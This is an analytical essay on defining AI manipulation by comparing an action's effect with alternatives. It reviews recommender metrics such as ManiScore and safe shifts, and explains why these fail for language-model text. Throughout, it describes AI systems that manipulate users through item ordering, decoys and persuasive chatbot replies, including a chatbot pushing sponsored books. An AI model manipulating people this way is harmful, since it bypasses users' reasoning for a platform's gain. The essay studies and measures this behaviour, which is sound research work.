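# Defining manipulation when the AI's action is free text

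## What an action-based definition of manipulation compares

Manipulation is a way of influencing what a person believes, wants or does. Guilt trips, scare tactics and exaggerated promises are familiar examples. Philosophers usually distinguish manipulation from rational persuasion, which gives a person facts and reasons to weigh, and from coercion, which takes away the person's options. An AI system rewarded for clicks, purchases or approval can learn to manipulate people without any designer intending it, as Carroll, Chan and colleagues explain in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023). Researchers therefore want a definition precise enough to calculate with.

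Under one candidate, the action-based definition, an action is manipulative because of how its effect on a person differs from the effects of other actions the system could have taken. Researchers developed this definition for recommender systems, which pick videos, songs or products from a catalogue. A chatbot's language model acts by writing text and has no catalogue to pick from, which makes the comparison much harder to set up.

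### A disputed concept

The two concepts closest to manipulation, rational persuasion and coercion, are fairly clear. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026), by Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues at Google DeepMind, describes rational persuasion as influence that succeeds only if the evidence survives the target's own scrutiny, and coercion as a forced narrowing of the target's choices. It describes manipulation as influence that deliberately bypasses or weakens the target's capacity to reason.

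Klenk (2024), in *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation*, objects that placing manipulation between persuasion and coercion gives no criterion for identifying it. Dressing up for a job interview, for example, is neither rational persuasion nor coercion, but it does not look like manipulation either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised March 2026) sorts most existing accounts into those that treat manipulation as bypassing reason, as trickery or as pressure. All of them face counterexamples. A definition that requires manipulation to be hidden from its target excludes nagging, which people notice, and one that requires a trick excludes peer pressure. An older version of the entry reports the philosopher Felicia Ackerman's conclusion that none of the features usually listed is either necessary or sufficient for manipulation. *An Elusive Concept*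 (2025), a chapter in a Cambridge University Press book, raises the suspicion that no definition will capture manipulation.

An action-based definition avoids part of this dispute because it requires no view about what the system intended. In *Understanding or Manipulation*, Zhu, Qin and colleagues (2022) measured manipulation by recommenders and deliberately left motives aside. They hold that the harm to the user is the same whatever the motive.

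An effect alone does not separate manipulation from good advice, because a sound argument changes minds too. Akbulut and colleagues measured how much people's beliefs and behaviour changed after a chat with a model, relative to people who had read static information cards. They called the result "persuasive efficacy" rather than "manipulative efficacy" because honest persuasion may account for some of the change. Definitions based on manipulative cues or intentions have other ways to draw the line. An action-based definition has only its comparison, so its ability to distinguish manipulation from honest persuasion depends almost entirely on what it compares the action with.

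### Slates, policies and responses

In the set-up that Zhu and colleagues describe, a recommender retrieves a small set of candidates from the full catalogue, scores and sorts them, reorders the top of the list and displays the result, called the slate. The user's clicks then become training data for the system. A policy is the rule that chooses each slate based on what the user has previously seen and chosen. A definition of manipulation can apply to a single slate or to a whole policy. Policies matter because some influence takes time. As Carroll, Chan and colleagues note, no recommender can make a user addicted in one step, but one that plans over many steps might.

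To judge an action by its effect, one has to know how people react to it. A response model is a function that gives the probability of each human reaction to an action. In Zhu and colleagues' version, the inputs are a user's characteristics, one item and the whole slate around it, and the output is the probability that the user clicks on that item. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, use a more specific form in their experiments. They represent the user's preferences by a vector *u* and each item by a vector *x*, so that the product *x*ᵀ*u* is the value the user gets from the item. The probability that the user chooses *x* from slate *s* is then

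P(*x* | *s*, *u*) ∝ P(*s* = *x*) · exp(β *x*ᵀ*u*)

where P(*s* = *x*) is the item's share of the slate and β sets how reliably the user goes for the better match. At β = 0 preferences play no part, and at a large β the user nearly always takes the best match on offer.

The response model supplies counterfactuals, which are statements about what would have happened under a different action. A user sees only one slate at a given moment, so nobody observes how she would have reacted to another. Researchers have to predict that reaction with a model or estimate it from an experiment in which comparable people see different slates. Both research teams ran their tests on simulated users, so they could compute how a user would react to any slate.

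People can react differently to the same items in a different order because they decide with limited attention, memory and time, and rely on rules of thumb. Order would not affect the perfectly rational chooser of economic theory, who has complete information about the options, foresees the consequences of each and can work out which is best. The economist Herbert Simon proposed replacing this figure with one whose rationality fits the information and computing capacity that real organisms have. He named the idea bounded rationality, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* recounts.

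A recommender can exploit those limits. In one of Zhu and colleagues' simulations, a reordering algorithm used the tendency to choose an item after seeing similar but worse ones in the same list. *Bounded Minds, Generative Machines* (Liu, 2025) describes a conversational version, in which a student asks a chatbot for study resources and gets a free textbook, a reasonably priced course and an overpriced "platinum package". The package adds little, but it makes the course look like the balanced choice.

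Bounded rationality also makes a comparison informative. If the same person would respond differently to two slates that hold the same items, something about the arrangement must explain the difference.

### The four-part template

Action-based definitions differ in detail, but they share a template with four parts:

1. an action space *A*, the set of all actions the system could take;
2. a response model *R*(*y* | *a*), the probability that a given person reacts with *y* after action *a*;
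3. a reference action *a*₀, or a distribution over actions, which stands for non-manipulative behaviour;
4. a measure *D* of the gap between the two effects.

The score of an action is *D*(*R*(· | *a*), *R*(· | *a*₀)), and the action counts as manipulative when the score is large enough. When the reaction is binary, such as buying or not buying, *D* can be the difference *R*(buy | *a*) − *R*(buy | *a*₀). Some definitions add a condition about who gains. Zhu and colleagues count a change in the user's preferences as manipulation only if it also brings the platform more revenue, through clicks or purchases.

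ManiScore fits the template because it compares one ranking with another ranking of the same items. The "safe shifts" of Carroll, Dragan and colleagues also fit, because they compare a policy with several things, including a recommender that picks at random.

The action space and the response model are matters of fact, at least in principle. A system either can or cannot show a certain slate, and people react to it in some particular way, even if that is hard to find out. Choosing the reference and the gap measure, however, requires a judgement about which influence is acceptable. Carroll, Chan and colleagues raise this problem for the seemingly natural reference, the absence of a recommender. That could mean a random feed, a reverse-chronological feed, a competitor's recommender or no platform at all. And if users left to themselves would have drifted towards more polarised views, it is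 far from obvious that their drift should be the standard.

### What a fixed catalogue supplies

Recommender researchers can fill in the template because the catalogue does a good deal of the work for them.

Researchers who study recommenders can list the alternatives because every slate is drawn from a known catalogue. A catalogue of 1,000 items yields almost 10³⁰ ordered slates of ten, which is too many to try, but a researcher can test each item separately. Zhu and colleagues do this before any recommender interacts with their simulated users. They show each user the items one at a time, each as its own slate, and record the probability of a click. With 1,000 calls to the response model per user, they measure the user's initial preferences over the whole catalogue without any influence from neighbouring items or earlier slates.

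Researchers can also use the catalogue to build a reference. They can reorder the slate that the system showed or draw items from the catalogue at random. Either way, the reference is something the system could have shown, and nobody has to compose it. People can still dispute whether a random feed is neutral, but the procedure makes clear what the feed is.

In a catalogue, an item is separate from its presentation. A video is the same whether it is listed first or ninth, so a researcher can hold the items constant, vary their order and attribute any change in response to the order. Zhu and colleagues accordingly limit their claims to manipulation through the order of items within a slate and the sequence in which a user sees them over time. They say that they do not have a definition for manipulation from every source. In their calculation, a frightening or misleading video is just another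 item with a click probability.

That restriction is a minor problem when the system only arranges what other people have made, but a serious one when the system writes its own text. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) reports two experiments in which 2,012 people chose an e-book from a real catalogue. The researchers had marked a random fifth of the titles as sponsored, so people choosing at random would pick a sponsored title 20% of the time. Sponsored titles made up 22.4% of choices among people who used a search engine that moved those titles up the results, and 26.8% among people who used a chatbot that placed them first but kept their original descriptions. The difference between these two groups was not statistically significant. When the researchers instructed the chatbot to persuade people to choose the sponsored titles, the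 figure rose to 61.2%.

The catalogue still provides a baseline here because the researchers assigned sponsorship at random, but it does not account for the last 34 percentage points. The products and the interface were the same in both chat conditions, so most of the increase presumably came from what the chatbot wrote. Salvi and colleagues observe that the same model selects the products to highlight and writes their descriptions. A definition that compares only orderings would capture the small effect but miss this much larger one.

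### An invented example: the laptop warranty

The following smaller example and all its numbers are invented. A user buying a laptop asks the shop's chatbot whether to add a 90-euro warranty. The laptop has a 5% chance of needing a 300-euro repair, so the expected cost of going without the warranty is 0.05 × 300 = 15 euros, a sixth of the warranty's price. The warranty would save the user money on average only if the chance of a repair were above 30%.

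The chatbot could reply in many ways. For five of them, suppose that the response model gives these probabilities of a purchase:

| Reply | Chance that the user buys |
|---|---|
| No advice | 0.35 |
| Plain facts (the 5% chance and the 300-euro repair) | 0.15 |
| Frightening reply without the facts | 0.50 |
| Frightening reply with the facts | 0.40 |
| Typical sales reply | 0.55 |

The numbers are made up, but the drop from 0.35 to 0.15 has a basis in research on real warranties. In *The Effect of Product Misperception on Economic Outcomes*, Abito and Salant (2018) attribute the strong demand for extended warranties more to buyers' distorted ideas of how often products fail than to risk aversion. In their online experiment, which Quartz described, about 1,000 participants imagined buying a television. Some learned that an expert put the chance of a breakdown within three years at 5%, while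 the others had to guess and guessed far too high. Learning the true failure rate significantly lowered what people would pay for a warranty. In two field surveys reported in *How do people value extended warranties?*, Huysentruyt and Read found that consumers greatly overestimate both the likelihood and the cost of a breakdown. They also found signs that buyers ignore probability altogether and respond to how bad a breakdown would be. A frightening reply would exploit this tendency, so it is plausible that fear would still have some effect even when the 5% is on the screen.

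Given the table, applying the template takes one subtraction. If the plain facts are the reference, the frightening reply without the facts scores 0.50 − 0.15 = 0.35, or thirty-five extra buyers in every hundred. But somebody had to write those five rows by hand, out of all the replies the chatbot might have given, and nothing in the table shows that the plain facts are the right row to subtract. Nor can anyone separate the fear from the facts in the frightening reply that includes both, as a recommender can move a video down a list, because the sentences that state the 5% are also the ones that cause alarm.

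## How recommender definitions measure manipulation over a fixed set of items

The ManiScore of Zhu and colleagues and the safe shifts of Carroll, Dragan and colleagues both take their reference from the catalogue, but they build it differently. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) compares a policy with other policies for another purpose, to work out what the system intended.

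### Mirror: scoring every item alone

Zhu and colleagues built a four-stage simulation framework called Mirror. They first run the item-by-item test of initial preferences. They then generate training data by letting simple strategies show slates to the users. Next, they train recommendation algorithms on that data and let the trained algorithms interact with the same users. Finally, they compute the metrics.

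Write *M*(*u*, *d*, *D*) for the response model, where *u* is the user, *d* the item and *D* the slate. Write *u*⁰ for the user before any recommender has influenced her. Her initial preference for an item is then

φ(*d*) = *M*(*u*⁰, *d*, {*d*})

where {*d*} is a slate that holds nothing but *d*. The *K* items with the highest scores are the user's favourites, *F*. An item is a favourite only relative to the set it comes from. If the platform removed everything the user liked better, a mediocre video would become a favourite without any change in her tastes.

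All of this depends on the assumption, which Zhu and colleagues state openly, that a click reflects what the user prefers at that moment. They need it because click data don't show why a user clicked. But it rules out clicks made by mistake or against the user's better judgement. If reordering the items changes what she clicks, by assumption it has changed what she prefers.

The framework then needs two click rates. For a slate of *N* items,

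CTR = (1/*N*) · Σᵢ *M*(*u*, *d*ᵢ, *D*)

FCTR = Σ *M*(*u*, *d*ᵢ, *D*) over favourites only ÷ Σᵢ *M*(*u*, *d*ᵢ, *D*) over the whole slate

CTR, the click-through rate, is the average click probability. FCTR, the favourite click-through ratio, is the share of expected clicks that go to favourites. In the first version of their paper, Zhu and colleagues give the example of a slate of three items with click probabilities of 0.5, 0.9 and 0.4, where only the second item is a favourite. The CTR is 1.8 / 3 = 0.6 and the FCTR is 0.9 / 1.8 = 0.5.

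Neither rate alone is much use for detecting manipulation. CTR can be high because the recommender shows people what they like, and FCTR can be low because it recommends poorly. A slate would look suspicious if it got more clicks but fewer of them went to favourites, and judging that requires a baseline.

### ManiScore

The point of comparison is what Zhu and colleagues call an unbiased ranking. It contains the same items as the actual slate, in an order such that the click probabilities, given the user's initial preferences, never rise from top to bottom. Several orders may pass this test. Where they do, the definition uses the lowest FCTR and the highest CTR found among them, which gives the actual slate the benefit of the doubt. With *U* for the unbiased ranking and *D* for the actual slate, the manipulation score is

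ManiScore = exp( max{(FCTR*ᵤ* − FCTR*ᴅ*) / (FCTR*ᵤ* + FCTR*ᴅ*), 0} + max{(CTR*ᴅ* − CTR*ᵤ*) / (CTR*ᴅ* + CTR*ᵤ*), 0} )

The FCTR term measures how far the share of favourites has fallen, and the CTR term measures how far clicks have risen. In an invented example, the unbiased ranking has a CTR of 0.20 and an FCTR of 0.60, while the actual slate has a CTR of 0.30 and an FCTR of 0.40. The fall in favourites contributes (0.60 − 0.40) / (0.60 + 0.40) = 0.2. The rise in clicks contributes (0.30 − 0.20) / (0.30 + 0.20) = 0.2. The score is exp(0.2 + 0.2), or about 1.49.

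A slate with no fall in favourites and no rise in clicks scores exactly 1, and the ceiling is *e*², about 7.4. So the score goes up with CTR and down with FCTR. (One sentence in the paper has these two correlations the wrong way round.)

Because the formula adds the two terms, either one alone can raise the score above 1. If the slate in the example had raised clicks to 0.30 and left the share of favourites at 0.60, its score would still be exp(0.2), about 1.22. This does not fit well with the verbal definition, which requires both a change in the user's preferences and a gain for the platform.

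An example from the first version of the paper shows how much this matters. A traveller chooses among three forms of transport, each with a time and a price on a scale from 0 to 1:

- a fast, expensive one (time 0.1, price 0.8);
- a slow, cheap one (0.8, 0.2);
- a decoy (1.0, 0.4), which is both slower and dearer than the cheap one.

The traveller prefers a low total, so the fast option is the favourite. The traveller always looks at the top position, at the second 80% of the time and at the third 60%. The response model also includes regret, so an option becomes less attractive when the traveller has seen others that beat it on time or price. The cheap option gains from appearing next to the decoy, which it beats on both time and price.

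With the favourite on top, the click probabilities are 0.38, 0.24 and 0.14, which gives a CTR of 0.256 and an FCTR of 0.499. With the cheap option and its decoy on top and the favourite at the bottom, the probabilities are 0.39, 0.21 and 0.19, so the CTR rises to 0.264 and the FCTR drops to 0.242. The decoy slate has a ManiScore of about 1.44 relative to the order with the favourite on top.

The control case casts doubt on this apparent success. Zhu and colleagues replaced the decoy with a middling option that makes neither of the others look better. When they moved the favourite from top to bottom, the CTR stayed at 0.266 and the FCTR fell from 0.451 to 0.214. By the same formula, this slate scores about 1.43, nearly the same as the decoy slate, although it exploits no decoy and earns the platform no extra clicks. Almost all of the score in both cases comes from putting the favourite where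 the traveller is less likely to look, which an incompetent recommender might also do.

The definition of an unbiased ranking also has a gap. Read literally, it requires click probabilities within the slate to be in descending order, so the decoy slate passes with 0.39, 0.21 and 0.19. It would then serve as its own reference and score exactly 1. Zhu and colleagues evidently mean a ranking by the scores items received when shown alone, because the "Unbiased Oracle" in their experiments sorts items that way. This reading is sensible, and it makes the definition depend entirely on the stage at which simulated users view every item in isolation.

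### What the simulations found

To get closer to real behaviour, Zhu and colleagues used a neural network that imitates people's clicks in a dataset of web searches. They took 35,000 queries with ten candidate documents each. In each interaction, the system received a random five of the ten and ordered them. Five items have only 120 possible orders, so a "Greedy Oracle" with access to the response model could try them all and pick the one with the most expected clicks. Half of the training data came from this strategy and half from the unbiased strategy.

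| Ranking method | CTR | FCTR | ManiScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unbiased Oracle | 0.196 | 0.838 | 1 |
| DeepFM | 0.201 | 0.747 | 1.122 |
| LambdaFM | 0.201 | 0.719 | 1.154 |
| SetRank | 0.203 | 0.729 | 1.138 |
| Greedy Oracle | 0.232 | 0.550 | 1.384 |

DeepFM scores each item separately. SetRank, a reranking method, processes the whole slate together and can therefore learn how items affect their neighbours. Zhu and colleagues conclude that rerankers trade favourites for extra clicks. The results are consistent with this, but the gap is small. SetRank gains about two clicks per thousand items shown over DeepFM and loses under two percentage points of favourites. The two oracles differ much more, so the order of a slate can matter far more than it did with these algorithms.

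LambdaFM uses the same architecture as DeepFM but learns from pairs of items. It sends a smaller share of clicks to favourites than SetRank does and also gets slightly fewer clicks. Zhu and colleagues take this as a sign that not every departure from users' preferences is an effective manipulation. LambdaFM still has the highest ManiScore of the three trained methods, again because the score's formula is additive.

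The training data had a larger influence than the choice of algorithm. As the Greedy Oracle's share of the data grew, all three methods tended to get more clicks and send fewer of them to favourites. When trained on data that Zhu and colleagues describe as purely greedy, DeepFM put the user's favourite item at position 2.56 out of 5 on average and her least favourite at 3.47, while SetRank put both at about 3.00, the middle position. A recommender normally learns from the logs of whatever system ran before it, so it can learn to exploit users before it has served any.

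Some influence works through the sequence of slates rather than the order within one. For this, Zhu and colleagues define Preference Shift. They rank the user's favourites before the first round, rank them again after round *r*, and compare the two lists:

PS*ᵣ* = 1 − (1 − *p*) · Σ*ₙ* *p*ⁿ⁻¹ · (items shared by the top *n* of both lists) / *n*

If the lists begin A, B, C and A, C, D, the shared fractions are 1, 1/2 and 2/3. The parameter *p* sets how much weight the lower positions get. The measure is 0 for identical lists and 1 for lists with nothing in common. To produce the second list, the researchers have to determine again, for every item in the set, how the changed user would respond to it alone. This is easy in a simulation, but no platform could do it with a real person.

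In a simulation with 100 documents on ten topics, users had a limited time budget, and higher-quality documents used up less of it. A "Planner Oracle", which chose topics for their long-run clicks, got fewer clicks than the unbiased strategy for the first nine rounds and more from the tenth round on. Its overall click-through rate (CTR) was 0.386, against 0.363 for the unbiased strategy. Its share of clicks on favourites (FCTR) was lower (0.280 against 0.669), and its Preference Shift was higher (0.020 against 0.002). A trained network that used the user's recent clicks came closer to the planner (CTR 0.383, FCTR 0.320) than one that ignored them (CTR 0.373, FCTR 0.528).

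Zhu and colleagues found a similar pattern in a test built on logs from NetEase Games. They trained three kinds of model, each in a static version that ignored clicks made during the interaction and a dynamic version that used them. When the training data came from a click-maximising policy, the dynamic version always got more clicks overall but fewer on favourites. The difference was largest for BERT4Rec, whose CTR was 0.457 in the static version and 0.495 in the dynamic one, while its FCTR fell from 0.695 to 0.611.

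Two details weaken the conclusion that sequential recommenders are more manipulative than static ones. When most of the training data came from the unbiased strategy, the static versions looked worse instead. Preference Shift also hardly moved, from 0.756 to 0.769 for BERT4Rec. The unbiased strategy, which kept ranking items by what the simulated users had liked at the start, produced a shift of 0.650, so most of the change in their tastes happened even under that strategy.

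In the NetEase test, the catalogue was fixed but allowed too many possible slates to try one by one, so Zhu and colleagues could not build a Greedy Oracle. They instead used a policy trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions bring reward. That policy gives a high number of clicks to compare against, but nobody knows whether it is the highest possible. Zhu and colleagues could still use the single-item scores and the unbiased ranking at this scale.

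### Influence that is not manipulation

Carroll, Chan and colleagues object that Zhu and colleagues conflate manipulation with influence by counting any significant change in preference as manipulation. People also change without being manipulated, and many of those changes are good for them. A news recommender that keeps its readers informed changes what they believe. A tutoring system that orders mathematics exercises so that students learn faster is meant to change the students, and has an incentive to do so.

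In the published version of the Mirror paper, Zhu and colleagues state a revenue condition that they had not stated in the first version. The condition excludes some harmless changes, but not all of them. For example, if a reader discovers a new author through a bookshop's recommendations and then buys all the author's novels, the case satisfies both halves of the definition even though the bookshop hasn't manipulated the reader.

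The planner in the paper's own artificial test gets its extra clicks by moving users towards topics with higher-quality documents. It scores as the most manipulative strategy in the experiment on both Preference Shift and FCTR, although a parent who guided a child's reading in the same way would attract little criticism.

The objection is stronger against Preference Shift than against ManiScore. Preference Shift compares a user's preferences with her earlier ones, so everything that happened in between counts against the recommender, including whatever she learned. ManiScore compares two orders of the same items. Reordering gives the user no new reasons to want anything, so if it changes her choice, one can at least suspect that it did so through the limits of her attention. But putting a good item first can also help someone with limited attention. The formula is meant to allow for this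 by measuring whether the clicks went to favourites.

Zhu and colleagues do not require intent in their definition, partly because they hold that the motive makes no difference to the harm and partly because intent is hard to observe. Most recommenders are black boxes, so an observer cannot easily tell whether a manipulative slate comes from deliberate design or from a model that has learned users' biases from the data.

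Carroll, Chan and colleagues find drawbacks both to requiring intent in a definition of manipulation and to leaving it out. Researchers have not agreed on how to measure a system's intent or how much of it to require. But without an intent requirement, a recommender that tries actions at random and happens to hit on a manipulative one counts the same as one that manipulates people reliably.

### Safe shifts and the random recommender

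Carroll, Dragan and colleagues accept that preferences will change and ask which changes to trust. They list some changes that seem unlikely to be a problem, which they call "safe shifts", instead of trying to define a good change. They flag a policy if it moves users far from these shifts. The approach is deliberately cautious, and because no list of safe shifts is complete, it will sometimes flag a harmless policy.

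Let *x*ₜ be the item the user chooses at step *t* under policy π. Let *u*ₜ(π) be her preferences at that step, and let *u*ₜ(safe) be the preferences she would have had if a safe shift had taken place instead. The distance between the two histories is

*D* = Σₜ E[ *x*ₜᵀ*u*ₜ(π) − *x*ₜᵀ*u*ₜ(safe) ]

Both terms use the same items and differ only in the user's preferences. In an invented example, a user values each video she picks at 0.9 after some weeks on a platform, but would have valued the same videos at 0.2 without the platform's influence. Each step adds 0.7 to the distance, so ten steps add 7. A large distance means the policy has led her to enjoy things she would otherwise not have cared for.

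This measure can be negative, if she would have liked the chosen items even more under the safe shift, so it is not a distance in the mathematical sense. It also misses any change in taste that doesn't affect the value of the items she chose. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues say that other measures could easily replace it.

The crudest choice of safe shift is no shift, which sets *u*ₜ(safe) to the user's initial preference at every step. The measure then has the same weakness as Zhu and colleagues' Preference Shift, because minimising it would mean trying to keep users' preferences exactly as they were.

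The more interesting candidate is the natural preference shift. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues imagine a user who can access and take in all content directly, instead of seeing only a small, biased slate. Any preferences she developed would be ones she came to by herself. Because nobody can collect data on such a user, they approximate her preferences with those that an ordinary user would develop if a recommender showed her random slates.

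A random recommender approximates the ideal in that it pursues no goal and its slates give the user an undistorted impression of what the catalogue contains. Unlike the ideal user, though, she sees only a few items at a time and has the attention of an ordinary person. Both versions require the catalogue to be a definite collection, because the ideal user must have access to "all content" and a random slate must be drawn from some distribution over that content.

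Carroll, Dragan and colleagues tested the idea on simulated users whose tastes are directions on a circle. Items are directions too, and an item's value to a user depends on the angle between them, from 1 for a perfect match to −1 for the exact opposite. The users start out around 130°, and at each step they drift towards tastes that would be easier to satisfy with the feed they expect. The researchers made users most predictable near 270°, and a recommender gets more engagement from predictable users, so a far-sighted system would have something to gain from changing them.

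The system's action space was in principle every possible slate, but the researchers cut it to six slate distributions to make training easier. Each was centred on a different part of the circle, and none was the random feed, an even mix of all directions. They trained a myopic policy, which maximises engagement at the current step, and a reinforcement learning (RL) policy, which maximises it over the long run. They then trained both again with a penalty for leaving the safe shifts. The table gives the total value of the items that users chose, measured under three sets of preferences.

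| Policy | Preferences users had | Initial preferences | Preferences under a random feed | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| RL, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Myopic, penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| RL, penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

The unpenalised RL policy has the highest engagement, at 7.49, but users whose tastes had been shaped by a random feed would have valued the same items at −1.09, a difference of 8.58. For the penalised RL policy, this difference is only 0.71. Its difference from the initial preferences is −0.93, so users would have liked the items more with the tastes they began with.

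The penalised policy was maximising the sum, with equal weight on each column, so the rise from 6.33 to 16.05 is less impressive than it looks. It does show that a system can learn to stay near the safe shifts when rewarded for doing so, but the simulation cannot establish whether users are better off. Engagement fell from 7.49 to 5.28, or about 30%, which is more than the "slight expense" that Carroll, Dragan and colleagues report.

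These results come from a setting in which the researchers knew exactly how users' tastes change. A platform would have to estimate this from past slates and choices. When the researchers replaced the true dynamics with a model trained on such records, the penalised policy still scored higher on the true measure, at 15.52 against 3.36. The model estimated these scores at 15.15 and 7.17, so it ranked the policies correctly but roughly doubled the worse one's score. The training data was also favourable. In half of the records, an earlier recommender had shown the even mix of content 80% of the time, so the data included many users in conditions close to the reference.

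Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, call the reasoning behind the penalty promising but the execution lacking. They object that the random slate is a pragmatic stand-in that ignores which preferences users want to have. One of them dislikes mushrooms but wishes he liked them, because he feels he is missing out. A recommender that changed his taste would be helping him. A random feed would probably leave his taste unchanged, so the distance formula would count that help as a departure from the safe shift.

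Ashton and Franklin argue that only a person's meta-preferences (her preferences about her own preferences) can distinguish welcome changes to her preferences from unwelcome ones. A recommender could ask for her consent before changing them, much as film ratings warn viewers. They admit this would not solve the problem, because a system could first change the meta-preferences and then get consent for the other changes.

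The mushroom example seems right. Researchers can use the random feed to see what would have happened without a recommender that had aims of its own, which is useful for understanding influence. But the user would not necessarily have endorsed that result, and Carroll, Dragan and colleagues describe the comparison only as a way of flagging policies for investigation.

### Intention relative to a set of policies

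Ward and colleagues define intention, which many accounts of manipulation require but Zhu and colleagues leave out. Their definition compares what a system did with what it could have done instead. They do not define manipulation itself.

For example, suppose Alice waters her plants and they grow. If they were certain to grow anyway, she would not water them, so she intends to make them grow. Now suppose Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car in the process. He would still want to start the fire if the car were certain to be destroyed anyway, so he does not intend to destroy it, even though he knows about the car.

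To make this precise, Ward and colleagues use a causal model with variables for what the system observes, what it decides, what happens next and how much utility it receives. Each variable has a finite set of possible values. Their main example is a recommender that wants watch time:

- the user prefers comedy or drama, with equal probability, and the system knows which;
- the system shows comedy, drama or something addictive;
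- the user watches if the content matches her preference or is addictive, and otherwise does not;
- the system gets a utility of 1 if she watches and 0 if she does not.

A policy assigns one of three kinds of content to each of two kinds of user, so there are 3² = 9 policies. Four are enough to see how the definition works.

| Policy | Comedy fans see | Drama fans see | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
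| Helpful | comedy | drama | 1 |
| Addictive | addictive | addictive | 1 |
| Always comedy | comedy | comedy | 0.5 |
| Reversed | drama | comedy | 0 |

Suppose that the system follows policy π. The definition needs a reference set, REF(π), of policies that the system could have followed instead. The system intentionally causes an outcome if some policy π′ in that set satisfies

E[utility of π] ≤ E[utility of π′, with the outcome fixed as it would be under π]

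and if one cannot fix any less and still satisfy it. In words, the alternative would have been just as good for the system if only it had come with that outcome guaranteed. The requirement to fix as little as possible keeps side effects like Alice's car out of the intention.

The addictive policy has a utility of 1, and the reversed policy has a utility of 0. If all users are certain to watch, the reversed policy also gets 1, and the inequality holds. If only one kind of user is certain to watch, the reversed policy gets 0.5, which is too little to satisfy the inequality. The system therefore intends both comedy fans and drama fans to watch.

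Suppose some users fall asleep with the app running, and the system gets its reward for them too. They "watch" under every policy, so guaranteeing that they watch makes no difference, and the definition doesn't count their watching as intended. Ward and colleagues show that a system can intend an outcome only if, in its own model of the world, its decision is an actual cause of that outcome. An earlier definition by Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner gives the wrong result in this case. It implies that the system intends people to watch only when they fall asleep, since that is the best outcome the system could get.

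Everything in this calculation depends on the reference set. Compare the addictive policy with the always-comedy policy alone, and the inequality needs a guarantee only for drama fans, so only their watching is intended. Compare it with the helpful policy alone, and the inequality holds with nothing fixed at all, because the helpful policy already earns 1. By the letter of the definition, the addictive recommender would then not intend anyone to watch. Ward and colleagues say that the set should contain policies the system could have followed, but they leave its membership to whoever applies the definition. (They also give a behavioural version that does without the set.)

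A more basic limitation is that the definition finds the same intention behind both optimal policies. Compared with the reversed policy, the helpful policy also needs a guarantee for both kinds of user, so it also intends them to watch. That result is correct, since both systems aim for watch time. The policies differ in their means, which the model can identify only because someone labeled one of the three kinds of content "addictive" before the calculation.

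The definition would also miss harm to the user unless that harm helped increase the system's utility. Ward and colleagues prove that a system can intend an outcome only if the outcome lies on a causal path from its decision to its utility. If addictive content ruined the user's sleep but her sleep had no effect on watch time, the system could not intend the lost sleep, as with Alice's car.

With three kinds of content, a researcher can label each by hand and check all nine policies. But a recommender with 100 items and five kinds of user has 100⁵, or ten billion, policies, so the reference set can include only some of them. The researcher can still choose these systematically, for instance by taking every policy that shows all users the same item, because the 100 items can be listed.

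## Why comparing an utterance with every alternative fails

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and its vocabulary might contain 100,000 of them. In a reply of 50 tokens, or two to three sentences, the model could in principle write any token at each position, so there are (10⁵)⁵⁰, or 10²⁵⁰, possible replies, which is too many to list. *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (Pona, Kazemi et al., 2025) also points out that a language model's action space is hard to define because its actions are often only implicit in the text it writes.

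### Recommenders face large sets too

One could object that recommender researchers also had too many alternatives to test. There are about 10⁶⁰ ways to fill an ordered slate of ten from a catalogue of a million items. Zhu and colleagues faced the same problem in the NetEase test, yet they still had a reference for comparison.

The objection is right about size. The difference is that a recommender's large set has a structure that makes most of the testing unnecessary. *Reinforcement Learning for Slate-based Recommender Systems* (2019) shows this with a method called SlateQ, which estimates how much engagement a slate will bring in the long run. It rests on two assumptions. The user picks at most one item from each slate, and what happens next depends only on the item she picked, whatever else was on offer. It follows that

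value of slate *A* = Σᵢ P(*i* | *A*) · *q*(*i*)

where *q*(*i*) is the long-run value of the user consuming item *i*, and P(*i* | *A*) is the probability that she picks it. In a common choice model, each item has an attractiveness *v*, and the probability of picking it is its *v* divided by the sum for the whole slate, including the option of picking nothing.

Suppose a slate offers two videos with attractiveness 3 and 1, and picking nothing has attractiveness 1. The user chooses in proportion to attractiveness, so they pick the videos with probabilities 0.6 and 0.2. If the videos' long-run values are 10 and 20, and picking nothing has value 0, the slate's value is 0.6 × 10 + 0.2 × 20 = 10. For a catalogue of a million items, a researcher needs two million numbers per user, an attractiveness and a long-run value for each item, to calculate the value of any of the 10⁶⁰ slates.

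Real users don't always fit this choice model. In the model, adding an item can only make the others less likely to be picked, so it can't represent a decoy, which makes another item more likely to be picked. But the formula for the slate's value also works with more complex choice models, and items still have their own scores, which is all an unbiased ranking requires.

Words have no such scores. Adding "not" to "this laptop will break" makes a customer less likely to buy the warranty, but adding it to "you will regret buying this warranty" makes her more likely to. A table with one number for each of the 100,000 tokens would not predict the effect of either sentence.

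Larger units, such as factual claims, behave a little better. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had 19 language models try to change the political opinions of nearly 77,000 people in Britain. They found that each additional factual claim in a conversation was associated with about 0.30 percentage points more persuasion. This figure is a slope across eight persuasion strategies, some of which used more claims than others, so it does not give any particular claim a fixed effect that could be added to others. In the warranty example, the claim that 5% of laptops need a repair lowers sales, whereas a claim about the price of a new screen would probably raise them.

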